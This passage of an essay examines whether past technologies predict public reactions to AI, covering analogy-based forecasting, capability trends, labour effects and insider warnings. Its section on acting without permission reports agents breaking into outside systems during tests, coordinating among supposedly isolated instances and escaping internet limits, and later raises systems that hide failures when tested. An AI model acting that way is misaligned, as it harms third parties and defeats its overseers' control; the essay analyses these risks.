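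A restriction can also stay in place after the reasons for it no longer hold. Food irradiation, which kills bacteria and makes food last longer, is one of Hansen and Tickner's four false alarms. American regulators were slow to allow it because they worried about its effects on consumers' health.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* applies a stricter test, collecting only cases in which people gave up a technology because it might harm others, even though they could expect to gain a lot from it. A utility that cancelled a reactor to save money would not qualify. The collection is as selective as the archive of old fears, so it can show that restraint is possible but not how common it is.

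### Experiments on forecasting with analogies

Even a fair list of past cases is useful only if people can forecast from it. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tested this on eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts so that experts would not recognise them. Their procedure was as follows:

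1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the conflict and a list of three to six possible outcomes.
2. Each expert describes as many similar past cases as possible.
3. The expert notes how each case resembles the conflict and differs from it, rates the similarity from 0 to 10, and picks the outcome that the case points to.
4. The administrator takes the outcome of the highest-rated case as the forecast.

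Other experts simply chose the outcome they thought most likely.

| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | – | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 97 | 46% |
| – with one analogy | 53 | 38% |
| – with two or more | 44 | 56% |
| – with two or more, and direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

Unaided experts did barely better than guessing. The structured procedure helped, but more than half of its forecasts were still wrong. The dam dispute also raised both averages considerably, with 92 per cent of structured forecasts correct compared with 50 per cent of unaided ones. Without that dispute, the averages are 39 per cent for structured forecasts and 29 per cent for unaided ones.

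Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random. People who could think of several analogies may have been better forecasters for other reasons, although experts with more years in conflict management did no better than the rest.

The fixed rule itself seems to have helped. In 22 cases, experts made a forecast that contradicted their own analogies, and only 25 per cent of those forecasts were correct. Applying the rule to the same analogies would have got 45 per cent right.

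### Forecasting sales from earlier products

Companies face a problem closer to the spread of a new technology when they have to forecast sales before a launch. Many use the Bass model, which assumes that some people buy a product on their own initiative and others copy earlier buyers:

new buyers this year = (p + q × share of the market that has already bought) × people who have not yet bought

Here p measures how readily people buy without an example to follow, and q measures how strongly they imitate others. A new product has no sales data for estimating p and q, so forecasters use the values from older products.

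Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, tested this on 21 products launched in the United States after 1995, such as digital cameras and smartphones. They took p and q from 23 earlier products, including colour televisions, video recorders and fax machines. They compared features such as price, portability and purpose to find the closest matches. The errors below are percentages of each product's average annual sales.

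| Source of p and q | Average error |
|---|---|
| One earlier product, picked at random | 69% |
| The most similar earlier product | 65% |
| Average of the five most similar | 53% |
| Average of all 23 | 53% |
| The earlier product that fitted best, known only afterwards | 30% |

Forecasts based on the most similar product were not significantly more accurate than those based on a product picked at random. Averaging several products helped, but using more than five or six added little. These results overstate how well the method works, because the researchers assumed they already knew the eventual size of each market and left out older products whose sales did not fit the model.

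The 30 per cent error in the last row reflects hindsight. Once sales are known, forecasters can usually find an earlier product that would have given a much better forecast, but nobody could have identified it at the time. People who explain a technology's history by pointing to its perfect precedent also have the benefit of hindsight.

The later products also had higher values of q, meaning that buyers followed one another more quickly, perhaps because of the internet or because prices fell faster. This change was modest and limited to a single industry, but averaging more of the older products could not correct for it because they shared the same bias.

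Analogies give better forecasts when the cases are similar. In a study of more than a hundred Dell products, data on earlier products made forecasts for new ones up to 9 per cent more accurate, according to Kellogg Insight's *How to Predict Demand for Your New Product*. Demand for new kinds of products is harder to forecast. *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series* (Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva, 2014) cites research in which sales of such products took an average of ten years to take off. Some products' sales also grew rapidly, fell for several years and later recovered. A forecaster who looked only at the early years could have mistaken the slow starters for failures and the products whose sales fell for passing fashions.

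These studies all concern how a dispute ended or how many units sold. None tested whether analogies can predict how much harm a technology will do, and the argument from precedent depends most on that.

### The reference class problem

Any case belongs to many classes, and an outcome may be common in one and rare in another. The logician John Venn discussed this difficulty in 1866, and philosophers now call it the reference class problem. A narrower class leaves out cases that may have little to do with the one at hand, but its statistics are less reliable because it contains fewer cases.

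The cases already described can be sorted in several reasonable ways:

| Reference class | Members | What they suggest about a new technology |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that took over an occupation | Threshing machine, dial telephone, computer typesetting | Workers' fears for their jobs will prove right |
| Inventions that let people do something new | Telegraph, telephone, internet | People will welcome it, and the grandest hopes will fail |
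| Products with a slow, hidden harm | Leaded petrol, asbestos, chlorofluorocarbons | Early warnings will prove right, and governments will act late |

Someone who chooses the first row has largely decided, before looking at any evidence about the new technology, that workers will lose their jobs. The choice can feel like an observation because each row accurately describes the technologies in it. The third row also depends on hindsight, since nobody can say a technology belongs there until its hidden harm is discovered.

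People often stop at the first comparison that supports what they already want to do. Green and Armstrong describe how American officials approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, because they thought it resembled the port of Milford Haven in Wales. Two researchers pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show it was safe. Ten years later, a tanker ran aground at Milford Haven and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

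Checking how a whole class of similar cases turned out can greatly change a forecast, though the example here is only an anecdote. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team designing a school curriculum, and its members expected to finish a proposal in 18 to 30 months. He asked the most experienced member how similar teams had fared. The man recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. He had known this when he made his own estimate but had not used it. The project took eight years.

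Several precautions make it harder to choose a class of past cases because it gives the answer one wants. The forecaster can define the outcome before looking for cases, and ask people with opposing views to suggest them. Green and Armstrong recommend at least five experts, each of whom should list cases before considering how similar they are. Deciding in advance how to combine the cases prevents anyone from changing the rule to suit the result. The forecaster can then repeat the exercise with a different class. If the prediction changes, the range of predictions summarizes the evidence better than any one of them.

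These precautions reduce cherry-picking, but they can't identify the right class. Similarity ratings were useful in the conflict experiment, but similarity scores added almost nothing for electronics. Experts who know the same famous cases will also tend to produce the same list, and no procedure will help if there is no relevant case.

### What four or five cases can support

Suppose the four technologies had been a random sample of all technologies, their outcomes had been independent, and all four had turned out well. If a share r of all technologies turn out well, the chance of four good outcomes in a row is r⁴, which is above 5 per cent whenever r is above about 47 per cent. So even a perfect record in four cases would be compatible with technologies turning out badly about half the time. A fifth success would raise the threshold only to about 55 per cent.

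The real cases meet none of these conditions. Their results were mixed, and writers choose them because they are famous. The cases also overlap. Most of the evidence comes from Britain and the United States, telephone companies hired their managers from the telegraph business, and the early internet ran over telephone lines. If the four cases counted as only two independent ones, the threshold would fall to 22 per cent.

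A small number of precedents can mislead people into alarm as easily as into calm. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey. As far as scientists knew, every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. The American government set out to vaccinate the whole population and reached about 40 million people, some of whom died as a result, but the epidemic never came. Officials had good reason to take the risk seriously, but they were reasoning from only a few past cases.

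A few cases can refute a universal claim, but comparisons within a single case can support much more than a count of cases can. Caprettini and Voth compared thousands of parishes, and Feigenbaum and Gross compared thousands of cities. Such comparisons can show how reactions depend on conditions. For example, threshing machines led to less unrest where labourers could find work in a nearby town. To use that finding to forecast reactions to a new technology, someone still has to establish whether the people it displaces will have other work.

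## Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The argument from precedent depends on AI resembling earlier technologies in the ways that led people to adopt them and kept the most sweeping fears from coming true. Critics say that AI improves faster, reaches more kinds of work and can act in ways nobody authorised. They add that its makers are warning about it, and that it threatens people who have political influence. Each difference matters here only if it changes a prediction about how people will react.

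### Speed

American farmers took about 40 years to replace most of their horses with tractors. If AI changes people's work much faster than that, they may have to respond before they understand what it can do.

The best-known measure of AI's progress is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are AI systems that work through a task on their own using software tools. It then fits a curve of roughly this form to each agent's results:

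chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^k)

Task length is how long a task takes a person, and k measures how sharply an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. That chance is one half when the task length equals the agent's horizon, so an agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) repeated the work with more tasks, the rate depended heavily on the starting year:

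| Trend measured from | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The estimates for individual models are rough too. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the test to measure well, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. According to the same page, the people METR timed were new to each task, so a two-hour task may take an experienced employee much less time.

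The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. But much of the evidence for acceleration comes from programming and mathematics, where developers can train models by trial and error because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

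*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's results on a new set of longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker where a task needed judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

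Agents also do worse on real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates from the companies' own data that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates of these task lengths were 33 and 41 times as long. Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October. Both findings can be true because agents fail at some short tasks and complete some long ones. Employers who need reliable work will care more about Naam's figures than about the doubling, which matters more to forecasters.

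Progress could also speed up because AI companies use AI to develop AI. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), investigators concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They estimated that about 80 per cent of the acceleration could come from using AI, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). On those figures, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one (2 − 0.8).

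This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also acknowledged the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause, but that doesn't rule out companies' other inputs.

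The main reply is that people react to what AI does in their lives, and AI spreads into everyday use slowly. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so each organisation has to learn for itself how to use AI. They add that, measured by hours of use, people may have adopted generative AI more slowly than personal computers.

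Revenue growth suggests that AI is spreading faster than past technologies did. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Some customers use far more AI than others. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of the company's agents a day in October, up 62 per cent in a month. AI researchers are probably the easiest people to win over, much as large farms were for tractor makers, so their use of AI is a poor guide to how a hospital will use it.

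If AI spreads as fast as the research advances, the prediction that people will adjust gradually is the one most likely to fail. Workers would lose their jobs in mid-career, as the hand-threshers did, rather than having a generation to adjust. If AI spreads slowly, fast research will alarm experts well before it affects most workers.

### Breadth

Young women who could no longer become telephone operators became secretaries or worked in restaurants. Secretarial work was still open to them because dial equipment only connected calls. An AI system that writes code can also translate, answer customers' questions and draft contracts, so it may reduce hiring in several of the other jobs a worker could take, all at the same time.

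Suppose a worker could move to any of three other occupations, and each has a 30 per cent chance of shrinking. If the causes are independent, the chance that all three shrink is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

If one technology drives all three up or down together, the chance is 30 per cent. Each occupation is as safe as before, but the worker is about eleven times as likely to have no occupation to move to. A reader commenting on the Transformer article similarly argues that displaced workers recovered in the past because new sectors hired them and the gains were widely shared, and that AI may weaken both conditions.

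The clearest sign of damage is among young workers. In 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to show that employment had fallen among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, while older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. In their August 2026 update, employment in this group was 19 per cent below that of their peers. AI is probably not the only cause, since technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. The economists compared workers within the same companies, which partly addresses this problem, but a company can also cut its junior programmers for reasons that do not apply to its other staff.

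The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement". Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard had reached a similar conclusion in Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and ruled out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 1 per cent. Their data end in 2024, before companies made much use of AI agents.

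These results conflict less than they seem to. If people under 26 hold 8 per cent of the jobs in an occupation, a 19 per cent fall in their employment lowers the total by about 1.5 per cent. Newcomers can therefore fare badly without much change in the average, and a study that follows people with jobs provides little evidence about those who were not hired.

Some of the extra work produced with AI is worth little, which is also a reason to doubt fears of total replacement. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found in 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. Companies still needed people to decide what to build and to check it. In late 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, reported that the best agent could fully complete only 2.5 per cent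 of a varied set of real freelance projects, including architecture and video games. That figure is a year old and probably too low now, but it shows that a system can attempt many kinds of work without doing them well enough to replace anyone.

The breadth of AI's effect on jobs therefore remains more a forecast than an observation. If the forecast is right, people who lose work to AI will probably stay angry longer than the telephone operators did, because retraining will help fewer of them. Threshing machines likewise led to more riots where there was little other work nearby. Dial telephones mainly hurt women who were already operators, but so far AI seems to be hurting the next generation of workers, which fits the pessimism of young Americans in the polls.

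### Acting without permission

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation. An independent investigation published by METR in August found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them.

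Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly. In September OpenAI reported that another of its agents had got past limits on its internet access during training.

These cases show that agents pursuing an assigned goal can choose targets their developers had ruled out, and can do it together. They do not show that the agents wanted to escape or meant any harm. OpenAI had told its agents to hack something, and the failure was partly in containment, like a leak from a laboratory. The cases are also consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a tool that people can keep under control, because the companies stopped the agents.

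Earlier machines such as threshers caused accidents, but they couldn't move to another farm and start working there on their own. Software offers closer precedents for AI. In 1988 Robert Morris, a student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer far faster than he had intended. By a common estimate, it disrupted about a tenth of the machines then on the internet. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, and automated trading is thought to have played a part.

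Morris's program followed instructions he had written, and an engineer could find the mistake by reading them. Nobody wrote instructions telling OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so nobody could have predicted the attack by reading the code. People, including Norbert Wiener in 1949, worried about machines that would do things nobody had written instructions for long before such machines existed, but they had few real cases to consider.

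This would change the prediction that worry fades with familiarity. People relax around a machine because they learn what it will do, and they could lose that confidence if an agent behaved well for months and then did something unexpected. Reactions might then depend on single incidents, as attitudes to nuclear power did after Three Mile Island. The public has not reacted this way so far, since the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good barely changed between March and September. The companies did react. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer and paused more in September. The time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September, rising faster after the Hugging Face incident.

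### Warnings from the people who build it

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wrote that the world had no tools for deliberately controlling the pace of progress across the industry (Fortune, 2026), and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them.

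The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter did not call for a stop or a pause, so the request was milder than some headlines suggested. The blogger Zvi, who supported the letter, also read it as a request to prepare for slowing down later, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry and cooperating internationally. He committed Anthropic to bringing in outside evaluators on its own.

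Self-interest could explain some of this. Besides attracting attention and investment, a warning may lead to rules that a large company can afford to follow but its smaller competitors can't. Infobae notes that around the time Amodei asked for a slower pace, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and its models were improving twice as fast as before. But attracting the government's attention can also hurt a company. Fortune reports that earlier in 2026, Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its models.

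A self-interested warning is weak evidence of danger, but it is still evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company would issue a warning with 90 per cent probability if the danger were real and 60 per cent if it were not. By Bayes' rule, its warning multiplies the odds of danger by only 1.5. If a researcher with nothing to gain would warn with 50 per cent probability if the danger were real and 5 per cent if it were not, her warning multiplies the odds by 10.

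An obvious test is whether the companies slow down themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why that test may not work. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would prefer to cooperate. The table gives one company's payoff on an arbitrary scale:

| | Rival slows down | Rival keeps racing |
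|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company keeps racing | 4 | 1 |

Racing scores higher in both columns, so both companies race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. A company that sincerely fears the technology will then behave much like one that is only pretending. Better evidence of sincere fear would be a step that a company takes alone and to its own disadvantage. Anthropic took such a step when it gave METR eleven weeks of access to confidential data, but it then withheld most of the key evidence from the public.

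The employees' motives may differ from their employers' and from one another's. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), an MIT student paper that was not peer-reviewed, reports interviews with early signatories of a 2023 letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development. A signature alone does not show which danger the signer has in mind. Many employees also own shares in their companies, so a slowdown could cost them money.

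Nuclear physicists are a partial precedent. In 1939 Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep their results on chain reactions secret, but a French team published anyway. In July 1945, about 70 scientists on the American bomb project signed Szilard's petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the terms of surrender had been made public and Japan had refused them. Truman probably never saw it. After the war, physicists campaigned for international control of atomic energy, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a plan in 1946 and did not sign a treaty limiting nuclear tests until 1963.

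The physicists built a weapon for a government at war and had no product to sell. After Hiroshima, nobody had to take their word for what the bomb could do, but people who warn about future AI are asking the public to believe in something it has not seen. Insiders can also be more worried than events justify. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined genes from different organisms. The experiments resumed under strict rules the following year, and governments later relaxed the rules as the feared accidents did not happen.

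Calestous Juma's account of resistance as a fear of loss would not have predicted the letter, because many of the people asking for a way to slow AI down stand to get rich from it. Their warnings make it harder for governments to dismiss public alarm as ignorance. But the physicists' experience suggests that insiders can convince the public that a danger is real and still wait many years for an agreement.

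### Losers with influence

The professionals whose work AI threatens have better ways to resist than breaking machines, because they advise governments, write the news and sit in parliaments.

They have already had some success. In August 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy, with the support of the state's social workers, but still lets therapists use it for administrative work. Lawyers and doctors in most countries have a legal monopoly on part of their work, so an AI company may need their consent, or a change in the law, before it can compete with them. These rules may protect patients and clients as well as incomes, which makes them easier to defend than the Luddites' cause.

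But professionals may not resist AI together. If young workers continue to bear most of the damage, their senior colleagues could gain. A law firm partner, for example, can use AI to draft contracts, hire fewer juniors and keep the savings. The partner also has much more influence than a graduate who can't find a job. Professionals are also one another's customers, so a doctor may be glad of cheaper legal advice. Transformer attributes the Luddites' defeat to the winners outnumbering the losers, and that could happen again within the professions.

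Journalists and academics can publish their fears about AI, whereas farm labourers left few records of what they thought about steam ploughs. Future historians may therefore find more alarm about AI than most people felt.

If professionals do unite, the prediction most likely to fail is that opponents can't hold a technology back for long. They would probably delay AI through licensing rules, contracts and lawsuits, and the delay would vary between occupations. Programmers don't need a licence, so AI has spread quickly in their work. Disputes over data centres show that people who aren't protecting a profession can also oppose AI effectively.

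### When the first serious error cannot be undone

Societies learned to live with dangerous machines largely by making mistakes. Between 1816 and 1848, about 230 boiler explosions on American steamboats killed more than 2,500 people. Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838 and an effective one in 1852. Learning this way was slow and terrible, but after each explosion other boats were still running and others could learn from it.

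Trial and error does not work if the first serious error is also the last. Some researchers fear that a sufficiently capable AI system could escape human control for good. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project said after METR's November report that he was very worried humanity could lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, according to Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*. Few forecasters expect anything so soon, and his own group's central estimates for the most powerful systems had been later. The argument does not depend on his dates. If the chance of an unrecoverable error is p each year, then

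chance of at least one in n years = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to about 40 per cent over 50 years. Yet there would be about a 90 per cent chance of no disaster in the first ten years, so a safe decade would be poor evidence that the risk was small. By contrast, engineers could learn a great deal about boilers from ten years of records.

Rapid change makes it harder to learn from errors, even recoverable ones. If a capability doubles every seven months and a government takes a year to respond to an accident, the capability will have grown more than threefold by the time its new rule applies. If it doubles every four months, it will have grown eightfold. The 14 years between the two steamboat laws mattered less because boilers changed slowly.

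Narayanan and Kapoor answer that societies can prepare for errors they cannot predict. They recommend resilience, which means limiting the damage from a failure and recovering from it, whatever its cause. After the Flash Crash, for example, American regulators introduced more circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far too fast. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies and regulators to introduce AI slowly where mistakes could do serious harm, so that small failures show up first. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, since many of them would concentrate power in a few companies and governments.

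The 2026 incidents give this answer some support. They did limited damage, people noticed them, and the companies changed what they were doing. In that sense, they were the kind of small failures that Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to learn from.

These incidents also expose a weakness in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that the risks come mainly from deploying AI, and much less from developing it. The agents reached outside systems while companies were testing and training them, so introducing products slowly would not have prevented this. Gradual deployment protects people only if a system can do little harm before its release, and only if small failures come before large ones. A system that could detect when people were testing it might avoid small failures until it could cause a large one. Sceptics can rightly reply that nobody has shown this would happen in a system capable of causing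 a catastrophe, but any experiment that settled the question would have to be one from which people could recover.
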